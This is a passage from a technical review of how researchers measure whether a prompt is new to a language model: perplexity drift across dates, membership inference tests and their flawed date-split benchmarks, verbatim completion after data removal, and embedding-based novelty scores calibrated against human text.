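Subjects changed at very different rates. Perplexity was 22 percent higher on later versions of the documentation for PyTorch, a programming library released in 2016, but only 2 percent higher for NumPy, a much older library. On a mathematics question-and-answer site, the earlier models did slightly better than the final one. Li, Armandpour and colleagues also measured perplexity on just the proper nouns in Wikipedia. Perplexity on these was 8 percent higher in later passages that had changed and 6 percent higher in passages that had not, so new facts probably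 explain only a small part of the increase.

Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained small models on single years of three web corpora. For a model trained on year s and tested on year t, they calculated

$$\Delta L(s,t) = L(s,t) - L(t,t)$$

which is the extra loss compared with a model trained on the test year itself. It rose smoothly as the years grew further apart, and rose faster when the test text was newer than the training text than when it was older. The correction matters because documents in these corpora became more compressible over time, so the uncorrected loss could fall even as the text moved away from the training data.

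Some of the change comes from how Common Crawl collects pages. In 2017 it began to include many more websites, and Thomas and colleagues found that the mix of subjects changed most sharply that year. This may also help explain why the general web changed faster than news in TiC-LM.

Li, Guo and colleagues used 14 base models to compress monthly collections of text from 2017 to 2023. The table shows how much larger the compressed text was in 2023 than in 2017–2022 for gzip and for two of Meta's LLaMA models, whose training data came mostly from 2020 or earlier. The percentages are calculated from the published compression rates.

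| Text | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-65B | gzip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | +4.5% | +31% | −0.3% |
| BBC news | +4.9% | +10% | +2.2% |
| Code from GitHub | +7.0% | +14% | −9.6% |
| arXiv papers | −1.0% | −0.2% | −0.2% |

(The paper's text gives 20 percent for LLaMA-65B on Wikipedia, but its table of results implies 31 percent.) The comparison probably understates the effect of the cutoff, because the earlier period includes two years of text written after most of the training data.

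The gzip column helps separate novelty from difficulty. Code and Wikipedia text became easier to compress, one slightly and the other considerably, so it had not simply become more irregular. For news, some of the increase in perplexity may come from harder text. Recent academic papers were no harder to predict than older ones, perhaps because academic style changes little.

The larger model's loss rose more because it had started much lower. It may have memorized Wikipedia articles and then predicted them less well once editors had changed them. It still compressed the 2023 text better than the smaller model did. According to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), earlier research found that using a larger model doesn't by itself fix the decline on later text.

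Other researchers have widened the gap by training models only on old text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a model on English from before 1931 and scored almost 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. The loss per byte increased for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, ran a similar test on 2,344 events. Models trained on historical text had higher losses on events after their cutoffs, while a modern Llama model's losses stayed comparatively flat. The descriptions are all modern, so the increase probably comes more from their content than from changes in writing style. Levine and colleagues' test may understate the increase, because some later text had slipped into the training data and the model could name Franklin Roosevelt as president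 in 1936.

Liu's experiment links the loss most directly to what is in the corpus. The test text was a history of China's Qing dynasty compiled between 1914 and 1927. The loss of the model trained on pre-1840 texts, measured relative to that of Qwen2.5-7B, was 38 percent higher for events after 1840 than for events up to 1820. For four modern general models, the difference was 1 percent or less. In passages about events up to 1820, 17 percent of six-character sequences appeared verbatim in the training text, compared with 2 to 4 percent in passages about events after the 1840s.

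Liu then trained smaller models with and without the court records of the later reigns and other later books, which added 2.7 percent to the training text. The increase after 1840 was 33 percent without these texts and 16 percent with them. Missing sources were not the only cause of the increase. A model trained on text up to 1644 did worse on the events after 1840 than the one trained on text up to 1840, although neither had texts about those years. Liu attributes this to the 1840 model's greater familiarity with Qing official prose.

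New writing can still be very predictable. *Investigating the Fundamental Limit* (2026) compressed news articles from December 2025 with a system based on Llama 3, whose training had ended earlier. The system used 0.75 bits per character, while the ordinary compressor Zstd used 2.58. It compressed well-known literature even more, but the older training text evidently contained most of what it needed to predict the news.

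An increase of 18 percent is also small compared with the differences between individual texts. The human texts in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* had an average perplexity of 40.0 and a standard deviation of 19.3. One prompt's perplexity is therefore weak evidence of whether it is newer than the corpus, but an average over many texts can be much stronger evidence. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) estimates when a model's training data ends by finding the month whose versions of Wikipedia pages have the lowest average relative perplexity.

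### How post-training changes the score

Most of these measurements come from base models, which have not been through post-training. A base model's probabilities roughly follow the frequencies of tokens in its training text, but post-training changes those probabilities. A chat model may give a high probability to a polite opening that is rare on the web, so its perplexity no longer estimates how common a text is there.

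Post-training affects a historical model's style as well as its content. Luo and colleagues warn that ordinary instruction training would bring modern language into a historical model even if developers removed every modern fact. To limit this, they built their example answers almost entirely from words in the historical source passages. Levine and colleagues report that an earlier version of their pre-1931 model wrote in numbered lists after reinforcement learning, a style it presumably got from the modern AI model that graded its answers.

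Post-training can change a prompt's score far more than a difference in date does. On the WildChat messages that Naous and colleagues tested, the loss of Llama 3's assistant version was 1.9 bits per token lower than that of its base version, a difference about eight times the average increase on later web pages in TiC-LM. Both versions had the same pretraining corpus, so the difference does not reflect how new the messages were to that corpus. A researcher comparing prompts with pretraining text should therefore use the base model, but many commercial models are available only in post-trained form.

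## Testing whether a model was trained on a given text

Membership inference means trying to tell from a model's behavior whether a particular text was in its training data. The tests mostly use the same token probabilities as perplexity, but they give a yes-or-no answer. Researchers developed them largely to study privacy, so they call each test an attack. When the corpus is secret, a reliable test could identify prompts that aren't new to the model because they were in its training data. But the tests do little better than guessing on most pretraining text, and even a perfect test would not measure how new a text is.

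### The membership game

Researchers evaluate these tests with a game that Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *CheckMIABench*. The evaluator starts with a set of texts that were in the model's training data (members) and a set that were not (non-members). Each round, a coin toss decides which set the text comes from. The test receives the text and some access to the model, and returns a score. After many rounds, the evaluator checks how well the scores separate members from non-members. Getting a yes-or-no answer also requires choosing a threshold for the score.

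The game is fair only if both collections are random samples from the same source. A test that ignores the model will then be right about half the time, so any advantage must come from the model. Wang, Wang and colleagues give an example of an unfair game where every member begins with "The quick, brown fox jumps". A program that looks for this phrase would win nearly every round without using the model.

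### How the main scores work

The simplest score is the model's average loss on the text. Training lowers the loss on training text, so a low loss suggests that the text was in the training data. But the loss also depends on how predictable the text is, and most other scores are designed to correct for this.

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, compare several of these corrections. Two are the corrections already described for perplexity, which divide the loss by the text's compressed length (here with a program called zlib) or subtract the loss of a second model, called a reference model:

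$$s_{\text{zlib}}(x) = \frac{L_M(x)}{\text{zlib}(x)}, \qquad s_{\text{ref}}(x) = L_M(x) - L_{\text{ref}}(x)$$

Here L_M is the loss of the model under test, and a low score again suggests that the text is a member. The reference model should have trained on the same kind of text but not the same texts. This condition is hard to meet because developers all collect text from the same web. Duan and colleagues tried several reference models, and most worked poorly.

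Min-K% averages the loss over only the k percent of tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probability. It assumes that an unseen text will usually contain a few very surprising tokens, while training should have made even the unusual words in a text it included somewhat less surprising. With k set to 50, the four-token example from the previous section scores 2.5 bits, the average of its two highest losses. A neighborhood attack instead makes slightly altered copies of the text and checks whether the original has a lower loss than the copies.

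These scores all require token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025) use only the text a model writes. They give the model the first half of a passage, ask it to continue as closely to the original as possible, and collect 50 or 100 continuations. For each one, they calculate coverage, the share of the hidden half that lies inside a run of at least L words also found in the continuation. The score is the highest coverage of any continuation.

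For the limerick request about Dagny Okafor, the model would receive the first 12 words, ending with "sorted one column". The hidden half would be "of the travel budget and left the others where they were". If the best continuation included "left the others where they were" and no other shared run of four or more words, coverage at L = 4 would be 6 out of 11 words, or 55 percent. The method works poorly on a prompt this short because one phrase matched by chance can cover half of the hidden text.

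### Detection rates and false alarms

Researchers usually summarize a test by its AUC, which here is the chance that a random member looks more like training data than a random non-member does. Because AUC is an average, it can be low even when a test works very well on a few texts. If a test identified 5 percent of members with certainty and guessed at the rest, its AUC would be only 0.525. Researchers therefore also report the detection rate at a low false-alarm rate. They set the threshold so that, for example, only 1 percent of non-members pass it, and then measure the share of members that pass.

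Bayes' rule shows how much a positive result should change someone's mind:

$$\frac{P(\text{member} \mid \text{flag})}{P(\text{non-member} \mid \text{flag})} = \frac{\text{detection rate}}{\text{false-alarm rate}} \times \frac{P(\text{member})}{P(\text{non-member})}$$

In *CheckMIABench*, the zlib score detected 1.6 percent of members at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. If a text had a 50 percent chance of being a member beforehand, a flag raises that probability to 1.6/2.6, or about 62 percent. If only one prompt in a hundred was in the training data, a flagged prompt has about a 1.6 percent chance of being a member.

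Unflagged texts matter more to someone looking for new prompts, but the test is even less informative about them. At the same rates, not being flagged lowers a text's probability of membership from 50 to 49.8 percent. Even the 1.6 percent detection rate may be luck, because a classifier with no access to the model detected 1.5 percent of members in the same study.

### Results on the Pile

Duan and colleagues ran five attacks on the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters and were trained on the Pile. They drew members from the Pile's training portion and non-members from its test portion, using documents of more than 100 words and cutting them off at 200. For the largest model trained on the deduplicated Pile, the loss had an AUC of 0.513 across the whole corpus. The zlib score reached 0.515, Min-K% 0.521 and the reference-model score 0.558. No attack exceeded 0.6 on any individual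 source except GitHub.

One explanation is that the model processes each text only about once, among billions of others, so it retains little about any particular text. To test this, Duan and colleagues attacked models that had made several passes over subsets of C4, and the attacks improved steadily with the number of passes. They also attacked Pythia at different points in its training. The AUC rose quickly during the first few thousand steps and then generally declined as the model processed more data.

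Membership inference is also harder when non-members overlap with members. On average, 77 percent of the 7-grams in non-member GitHub files occurred in the training data, as did 62 percent of those in non-member legal documents. When Duan and colleagues repeated the attacks using only non-members with at most 20 percent overlap, the AUCs rose sharply.

However, that filter makes the game unfair because it selects the most unusual non-members and leaves the members unchanged. In *SoK*, a review of this research, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) measured the effect with a classifier that used only the word counts of each text and had no access to any model. The table compares the classifier's AUC on the filtered texts with the AUC of the best attack on the 12-billion-parameter model before and after filtering.

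| Source | Best attack, all non-members | Best attack, low-overlap non-members | Word counts alone, low-overlap non-members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.579 | 0.677 | 0.580 |
| General web pages | 0.582 | 0.644 | 0.539 |
| arXiv papers | 0.555 | 0.787 | 0.730 |
| Medical papers (PubMed Central) | 0.559 | 0.792 | 0.783 |
| GitHub | 0.690 | 0.908 | 0.860 |

For medical papers, the attack barely outperformed the word-count classifier. The earlier GitHub exception may have a similar cause. The word-count classifier had an AUC of 0.68 on GitHub files even when Meeus and colleagues used a milder filter that removed only non-members with more than 80 percent of their 13-grams in the training data.

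Duan and colleagues suggest that the attacks improved on low-overlap texts because a model assigns lower probability to text that is further from its training data. The scores may therefore depend more on how closely a text resembles the training data than on whether it was included. That would make them worse tests of membership, but they might be rough measures of novelty, with the same weaknesses as perplexity.

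### How benchmarks split by date misled researchers

Several earlier studies reported AUCs of 0.7 to 0.9 for similar attacks. Most studied models with no public test set, so they chose examples by date. The best-known dataset, WikiMIA, takes members from Wikipedia event pages written before 2017 and non-members from pages written after the start of 2023. A model released between those dates could not have trained on the later pages, and it very probably trained on the earlier ones.

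The labels are reasonable, but the member and non-member texts also differ in other ways. Meeus and colleagues credit Duan and colleagues with first pointing this out. When Duan and colleagues used Wikipedia articles from August 2023 or later as non-members, the reference-model attack's AUC on the largest Pythia model rose from 0.579 to 0.796.

In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tested how well one could identify training passages (members) without access to the model. A simple program that looked for dates in each WikiMIA passage detected 52.3 percent of members at a 5 percent false-alarm rate, and a classifier trained on word counts detected 94.7 percent. The best published attack, which used the model, had detected 43.2 percent. Methods without model access beat the best reported attack on eight datasets, four of which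 are in the table.

| Dataset | False-alarm rate | Members detected by best attack | Members detected without the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Project Gutenberg books | 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| arXiv papers, all earlier months against one later month | 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv papers, two consecutive months | 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |

Some of the clues were subtle. Meeus and colleagues reported that years were among the most useful words in WikiMIA. The Gutenberg dataset's creators had matched the books by original publication year, but the template text that Project Gutenberg adds to each book had changed over time. Even when arXiv papers were only a month apart, Das and colleagues found that "GPT-4" was about 25 times as common in the later papers, because OpenAI released the model that month.

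These results show that a high score on such a dataset is not evidence that an attack extracts anything from the model, though they don't rule it out. Duan and colleagues note that separating old members from recent non-members can still be useful in practice. For an unusually recent prompt, though, a date detector would take less compute and probably be more accurate.

The same problem affects evidence about commercial models. Hallinan and colleagues report that their coverage score had an AUC of 0.84 for GPT-4 on a newer dataset built like WikiMIA. They then made a harder dataset, which pairs the 2016 version of an article's opening summary with a version from 2024 or later, and the AUC for GPT-4 fell to 0.57. Part of the drop may occur because rewritten summaries can keep phrases from the old ones, but matching the topics evidently removed most of the apparent success. On the Pile, where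 members and non-members come from a random split, the coverage score's AUC was only 0.53 to 0.54 for the Pythia models.

They also report AUCs of up to 0.92 for the ordinary loss on post-training data, using the TÜLU family of assistants. The members came from instruction datasets the developers had chosen, and the non-members from datasets they had rejected. Word counts might well separate the two groups too, so the figure is weak evidence that post-training text is easy to detect.

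### Recent tests with matched samples

Wang, Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by using the order in which models processed their training data. The developers of Pythia shuffled that data beforehand and saved copies of each model during training. Wang, Wang and colleagues took the copies from step 97,000, about 95 percent of the way through the first pass over the data. Text the models had already processed served as members, and text still to come served as non-members. Because the data was shuffled, the two groups should differ only by chance. In support of this, classifiers with no access to the models told the groups apart about as well as chance, with AUCs of 0.490 to 0.505.

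None of the six attacks then did significantly better than guessing on models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, with AUCs from 0.487 to 0.513. This is probably the cleanest result available for ordinary pretraining text, although larger models may memorize more, and the attacks could do better on a single source, such as GitHub, than on a sample of the whole Pile.

*OLMo-Detect*, by Shi and colleagues, covers larger models and all stages of training. The members come from OLMo 2's training data. The non-members come from the same sources and passed the overlap filter described earlier. A search procedure chose members that matched the non-members in word frequencies and, where possible, in date and quality. A word-count classifier could not tell the two groups apart.

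Shi and colleagues tested 18 attacks on four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The zlib score and a method that learns from labeled examples tied for the best average AUC, 0.68. The learned method fell to 0.61 when the examples came from different kinds of text. On pretraining data alone, the zlib score averaged 0.59 and the best attack 0.61. Attacks that needed no labeled examples did only slightly better on larger models, with their average AUC rising from 0.56 on the smallest to 0.61 on the largest.

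Averages hide large differences between kinds of text. The table gives the average AUC of the eight attacks that scored at least 0.60 overall, and the average number of times each member occurred in the training data.

| Text | Average AUC | Copies in training data |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems with written-out reasoning | 0.90 | 1.25 |
| Arithmetic word problems (GSM8K) | 0.88 | 6.00 |
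| Competition mathematics with written-out reasoning | 0.74 | 1.50 |
| Web pages (DCLM-baseline) | 0.62 | 9.00 |
| WildChat conversations used as example answers | 0.62 | 2.00 |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| Academic papers | 0.50 | 1.12 |
| WildChat conversations used for preference training | 0.50 | 1.13 |

Most of the attacks' success comes from purpose-built mathematics datasets. Shi and colleagues found the same pattern in Olmo 3, where attacks on GSM8K had an AUC close to 1. The web pages occurred more often but were much harder to identify, so the number of copies does not explain the difference. Nor does mathematical subject matter, since the AUC for mathematical web pages was only 0.57.

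The WildChat rows are closest to deployment inputs, and the results there range from weak to no better than guessing. Membership inference might therefore help show that a developer trained on a benchmark such as GSM8K, but it could not reliably show whether an ordinary conversation was in the training data.

The AUCs of about 0.6 for pretraining data are somewhat higher than those in *CheckMIABench*. This may be because the OLMo 2 models are mostly larger and the sampled web pages had several copies each. The overlap filter may also contribute, since it removes familiar non-members but not familiar members. Matching word frequencies would not necessarily correct for this, because two texts can use the same words in different phrases.

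Shi and colleagues also ran the attacks on members chosen without matching, and the AUCs changed by up to 0.42. On mathematical web pages, perplexity's AUC rose by 0.29 while the zlib score's fell by 0.31. These shifts are a serious obstacle to using the tests on prompts, which differ from web pages in length, style and often date. A threshold that works on web pages could produce almost any error rate on a conversation log.

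### Attacks that use many reference models

The failures above could mean that the attacks are weak, or that models retain too little about individual texts for any attack to work. To find out which, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues pretrained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters (*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, 2025).

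They used the Likelihood Ratio Attack, or LiRA. For each attack, they took a pool of documents from C4 and trained 128 reference models, each on a random half of the pool. Any given document was therefore in the training data of about 64 reference models and missing from that of the others. This shows what loss to expect in each case. The attack then compares the target model's loss ℓ on the document x with both sets of losses:

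$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p(\ell \mid x \text{ in the training data})}{p(\ell \mid x \text{ not in the training data})}$$

A ratio above 1 favors membership. Unlike a single reference model, this method estimates how much difference training on that specific document would make.

LiRA beat guessing, with AUCs between 0.547 and 0.699 on models trained for one pass over an amount of data suited to their size. The AUC did not rise steadily with model size. It was highest for a model with 85 million parameters and only 0.553 for the largest model. More reference models would probably not have helped much, since doubling the number from 128 to 256 improved the AUC by just 0.2 percent.

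Repeating the training data made a larger difference. The AUC for one model was 0.620 after a single pass over its data, and 0.744 when Hayes and colleagues instead trained it with two passes over half as much data. For another model, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the tenth. This supports the explanation that individual texts are hard to detect after ordinary pretraining because the model is trained on each one so few times.

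LiRA was often wrong even about the documents it scored highest. Of the 1,000 highest-scoring documents for one model, 713 were in the training data, while guessing would have found about 500. Many predictions for individual documents could also change with the random order of the training data or the particular model under attack.

An outsider could not run LiRA on a large commercial model, because the attack requires a description of how the developer trained the model, similar data and enough computing power to train many copies. Hayes and colleagues regard their results as an upper limit on what attacks that need less computing power could achieve in the same setting. Conversational prompts would probably be harder to detect than the documents they tested, because the most detectable documents tended to be longer, and the average document in the main experiments had about 400 tokens,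 almost six times as many as the average prompt in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

### Near-copies and text removed from training

Even a perfect test, if one existed, would not measure how novel an input is. If a user pasted in a news article from the training data with one word changed in each sentence, the test would classify it as a non-member because that exact text was never in the corpus, even though almost nothing in it is new.

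Current attacks separate lightly edited training texts from the originals even when they fail to distinguish real members (texts in the training data) from real non-members. Duan and colleagues replaced 5 percent of the tokens in member texts with tokens of similar meaning, then applied a loss threshold that classified 10 percent of real non-members as members. Only 2.5 percent of the altered arXiv texts and 2.3 percent of the altered Wikipedia texts were classified as members, so the test identified lightly edited training text as training data less often than text the model had never processed.

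A broader definition would count a text as a member if it shares any n-gram with the corpus, as in the binary overlap rule for benchmarks. With n = 50, this would exclude a copy with a word changed every few lines, and with n = 5, it would include nearly every paragraph anyone writes.

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing a text from the corpus makes it new to a model. They trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. They then gave each model the first 25 tokens of 50-token passages from the beginnings of training documents, and collected every passage whose last 25 tokens the model reproduced exactly. The model with 1.6 billion parameters reproduced 151,598 passages. Finally, they deleted the collected passages from the training data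 and retrained the models from scratch.

The new models still completed up to about 40 percent of the deleted passages word for word. The filter had removed only exact 50-token matches. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues checked a random selection of the passages the models still completed and found near-duplicates of every one in the remaining data. Their strictest filter deleted any stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a passage, and the models then completed only about 1 percent. Many of those completions were predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

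Finishing a passage therefore does not prove that a model was trained on it, and a passage is not necessarily new just because a filter finds no long match. The models had learned these endings from similar text or from a pattern, and the researchers found no sign that the models were composing them creatively.

The team also built examples of this from passages published too recently for the models to have trained on. They made up to 2,000 damaged copies of a passage and briefly trained existing models on them. When random tokens replaced about half of the tokens in each copy, even a model with 500 million parameters learned to reproduce the original exactly. Randomly changing the case of letters generally worked too. Copies on the web with typing errors, missing punctuation or different capitalization could have a milder version of the same effect.

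Membership can also mislead in the opposite direction. The limerick request about Dagny Okafor could end up in a published conversation log and then appear once in a training corpus of several trillion tokens, which would make it a member. But Hayes and colleagues found that documents from early in training tend to be harder to identify later, probably because the model forgets them. If the model retained no trace of it, it would handle the request like one it had never processed.

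## Measuring distance in meaning with embeddings

Phrase searches and membership tests treat a thorough paraphrase as new text, even when the corpus contains the original. To measure semantic novelty, researchers need a score that changes little when only the wording changes. They usually get one by turning texts into embeddings and measuring the distances between them.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

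An embedding model is a neural network that turns a text into a fixed-length list of numbers. Developers typically train it on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a page that answers it. Training brings the lists for each pair closer together and pushes the lists for unrelated texts apart.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists u and v point in the same direction:

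$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top of the fraction is 24 and the bottom is 5 × 5, so the similarity is 0.96. Cosine distance is one minus the similarity, or 0.04 here. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), the similarity is 0 and the distance is 1. Real embeddings often have 1,000 numbers or more.

Zhu and colleagues used cosine distance to compare WildChat users' messages with one another. Comparing a prompt with a pretraining corpus uses the same calculation, but the corpus may contain billions of passages.

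### Nearest neighbors and density

The simplest novelty score is the one already given for semantic novelty, the distance from a text to the closest document in the corpus. This nearest-neighbor score depends entirely on one document. A density score instead averages the distances from a text x to the k closest documents, written N_k(x), where φ is the embedding model:

$$s_k(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{d \in N_k(x)}\left(1 - \cos(\phi(x), \phi(d))\right)$$

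*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) uses this formula, with k = 100, to measure how far a test question is from a set of training questions.

The two scores can rank the same inputs differently. Suppose one user sends a riddle that appears on only one obscure blog, and another asks for the limerick about Dagny Okafor. The distances below are invented.

| Input | Distances to the five nearest documents | Nearest-neighbor score | Density score, k = 5 |
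|---|---|---|---|
| Riddle from one blog | 0.04, 0.58, 0.61, 0.63, 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Limerick request | 0.27, 0.28, 0.30, 0.32, 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

The riddle has one very close neighbor in an otherwise sparse region. The limerick request has no very close neighbor but many moderately close ones, such as other comic verses about office life. The nearest-neighbor score is better for checking whether the corpus contains an equivalent text. The density score is probably a better guide to how much related material the model learned from, since the model may have retained nothing from a single blog post.

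Duplicates can make a density score misleading. If 100 websites had copied the riddle, its 100 nearest neighbors would all be the same text, and the score with k = 100 would drop to about 0.04. In a corpus like the Pile, where most documents are duplicates, a researcher would need to count each distinct text once.

One way to choose a cutoff for such scores comes from image recognition. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) measured the distance from each image to its k-th nearest training image and set the cutoff so that 95 percent of familiar images passed. For a classifier trained on small pictures of ten kinds of object, an average of 29 percent of unfamiliar images also passed, compared with 38 percent using the Mahalanobis distance. The nearest-neighbor method also does not require the embeddings to follow a bell-shaped distribution.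 These results may not carry over to a web-scale text corpus, which is far more varied than pictures of ten kinds of object.

### Calibration against human text

A cosine distance of 0.3 means little by itself, because typical distances vary with the length and subject of a text. Davydov and colleagues address this by comparing each score with scores for new human writing. They measured text written by SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models with public pretraining corpora, rather than text sent by users.

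Their method has three stages. They first split the corpus into passages of 512 tokens, with an overlap of 50, and embedded them all. For each text under test, they retrieved the 100 passages with the most similar embeddings. They then cut the text and the retrieved passages into chunks of a fixed length, from 50 to 500 tokens, and compared them using ColBERTv2, a slower model that matches texts token by token. Each chunk's raw score was its highest similarity to anything retrieved. Finally, they divided that score by the median for human-written chunks of the same length and kind:

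$$\text{calibrated similarity} = \frac{\text{raw similarity of the chunk}}{\text{median raw similarity of held-out human chunks}}$$

A result of 1 means the chunk is about as close to the corpus as new human writing is. A higher result means the chunk is closer, and therefore less novel.

Suppose five human chunks of 100 tokens have raw scores of 0.52, 0.57, 0.60, 0.68 and 0.83, with a median of 0.60. A model-written chunk of the same length with a raw score of 0.75 then has a calibrated similarity of 0.75/0.60, or 1.25, while one with a raw score of 0.48 gets 0.80. If the human median for 400-token chunks is 0.75, a 400-token chunk with a raw score of 0.75 gets 1. The same raw score can therefore be unusually high for one chunk length and ordinary for another.

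### What the SmolLM study found

For open-ended writing, Davydov and colleagues took 1,210 Reddit posts and scientific papers from Dolma, which was not in the models' pretraining data. When the models continued a 1,000-token excerpt from these documents, SmolLM's text had a calibrated similarity of about 1, and SmolLM2's was slightly higher. Text that the models wrote without an excerpt was closer to the corpus, probably because models without a prompt tend toward the most common kinds of text in their training data. The similarity of this text mostly fell as the chunks got longer.

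Novelty also varied by task. Nonsense is far from everything in the corpus and would count as highly novel, so Davydov and colleagues kept only correct answers to arithmetic problems and to TruthfulQA, a test based on common misconceptions. The arithmetic answers were relatively close to the corpus, probably because there are few ways to write out a correct solution. The TruthfulQA answers were much more novel. However, the human baseline for each test was its own set of reference answers, so the ratios have different denominators and don't establish which answers were closer to the corpus in absolute terms.

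Instruction-tuned models, which have gone through post-training, generally produced more novel text than the base models, most clearly in SmolLM2. When the larger SmolLM2 base model was asked what happens if you swallow gum, its answer that this was not harmful scored 4.88. The instruction-tuned version's answer, which mentioned a possible blockage, scored 0.51. Some of this novelty may arise because Davydov and colleagues indexed only the pretraining data, so phrases learned in post-training, such as "as an AI, I don't have personal experiences", count as new.

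Individual scores also seem noisy. In one arithmetic example, the base and instruction-tuned models wrote almost the same two-sentence solution, but the base model's scored 1.31 and the instruction-tuned model's scored 0.73. In the gum example, the base model's answer was also much shorter, which may account for part of the gap. Davydov and colleagues recommend the method for comparing groups of texts, not for judging single ones. The choice of baseline can affect group comparisons too. When they used a different set of human answers for TruthfulQA, instruction tuning still increased novelty, but the two sizes of instruction-tuned SmolLM2 swapped ranks in novelty.

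The corpus passages and indexes take up about 20 terabytes, and creating them took most of the project's 8,000 hours on H100 AI chips. Later analyses reuse the indexes, so they need little compute. For example, all the TruthfulQA results together took about an hour and a half on an H100 and 30 hours on ordinary processors.

### Applying the method to user prompts

A researcher could run WildChat prompts through the same indexes. The hardest decision would be choosing the human baseline. If the baseline were other WildChat prompts, the typical calibrated score would be 1 by construction, and the results would show only which prompts were more unusual than others. Recent forum posts would allow a comparison with ordinary new web writing, which is closer to what people usually want to know. The posts would have to be absent from the corpus and about as long as the prompts.

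Length is a bigger problem for prompts than for model-written essays, because many prompts are shorter than the shortest chunk that Davydov and colleagues used. Long prompts often combine an instruction with a pasted document. A single embedding of the whole prompt would mostly reflect the document, so the two parts need separate scores. The index should also include post-training data, for the same reason as in a phrase search.

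Building an index for a larger corpus is feasible but takes a lot of storage and computation. Six trillion tokens, the approximate size of the Olmo 3 pretraining mix, would make about 13 billion passages of 512 tokens with the same overlap. At 1,024 numbers per passage and two bytes per number, the embeddings alone would take up 27 terabytes. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) used embeddings to search for reworded benchmark questions, and embedding 260 gigabytes of text took about two days on eight H100 processors. At that rate, and assuming four bytes of text per token, six trillion tokens would take about 35,000 processor-hours, though a smaller embedding model would be faster.

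### Topic and task

Embeddings reflect a text's topic better than the task it poses, which is why the earlier request to sort words by rhyme could look familiar. They can also make a familiar task look novel. Two mathematics problems that use the same theorem can be far apart because one is about card games and the other is about bus routes.

*BRIGHT* (Su, Yen and colleagues, 2024) is a collection of 1,384 search queries. In its coding and mathematics parts, most of the relevant documents use the same algorithm or theorem as the query. *BRIGHT* scored embedding models from 0 to 100 on how well they placed relevant documents among the first ten results. The best model on a standard leaderboard scored 59.0 on ordinary search tests and 18.3 on *BRIGHT*.

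Newer general-purpose models have the same weakness. *Reasoning Quality Matters* (2026) reports that Qwen3-Embedding-4B scored 64.1 on ordinary searches but 16.3 on BRIGHT, and only 3.2 on competition mathematics problems. Models designed for searches like those in BRIGHT do better. *GEM* (2026) lists a score of 14.7 for ReasonIR-8B on the same mathematics problems, and *A Survey of Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) lists 38.1 for ReasonEmbed on BRIGHT as a whole. A novelty study that used one of these models might therefore recognize more shared methods, though it would still miss many.

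Wording can also influence embeddings. *Testing the Validity of Embedding-Based Similarity and Clustering for Handwritten Physics Solutions* (2026) describes a small test with five correct statements about the work done by an idealized heat engine, each with three flawed versions in similar words. The embeddings placed each correct statement near its flawed versions instead of near the other correct statements. A prompt with a new error could therefore look like a close copy of a correct web page.

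A language model's own internal states may be more sensitive to method. In *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic*, Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) clustered models' mathematical solutions first by word frequencies and then by the models' internal activity. With word frequencies, 82 percent of the clusters had a single dominant topic. With internal activity, 37 percent did, and the solutions in most clusters shared a method. They did not test embeddings, and they examined finished solutions, whereas a novelty score has to work from the prompt.

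### Errors from the model, the search and the sample

Distances from different embedding models are not interchangeable. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) measured how similar short English sentences are to documents in Dolma 3, the Olmo 3 pretraining corpus. The test sentences included 2,000 everyday ones from a site where volunteers write examples. Barmina and colleagues first removed any test sentence that appeared word for word in the corpus, including 826 of the everyday ones. The table shows the remaining sentences' average cosine similarity to the nearest of 10,000 randomly chosen documents, computed with two embedding models.

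| Sentences | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | bge-m3 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday sentences | 0.464 | 0.532 |
| Sentences from similar sources outside the corpus | 0.485 | 0.556 |
| Sentences from other documents in the corpus | 0.489 | 0.563 |

Switching from one model to the other changes the similarity by about 0.07, while the difference between everyday sentences and training text is only about 0.03, so a threshold chosen for one model would not work for the other. Models can also give different results for particular texts even when their averages are similar. *Diffusion vs. Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) compared two embedding models on the programming problems in BRIGHT. Each found a correct document in about 70 cases, including about 20 in which the other model failed.

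The last row of the table also shows the effect of sampling. The sentences in that row come from the corpus itself, but their average similarity to the nearest sampled document is only about 0.5. A search of the whole corpus would include their source documents, which would presumably be much closer.

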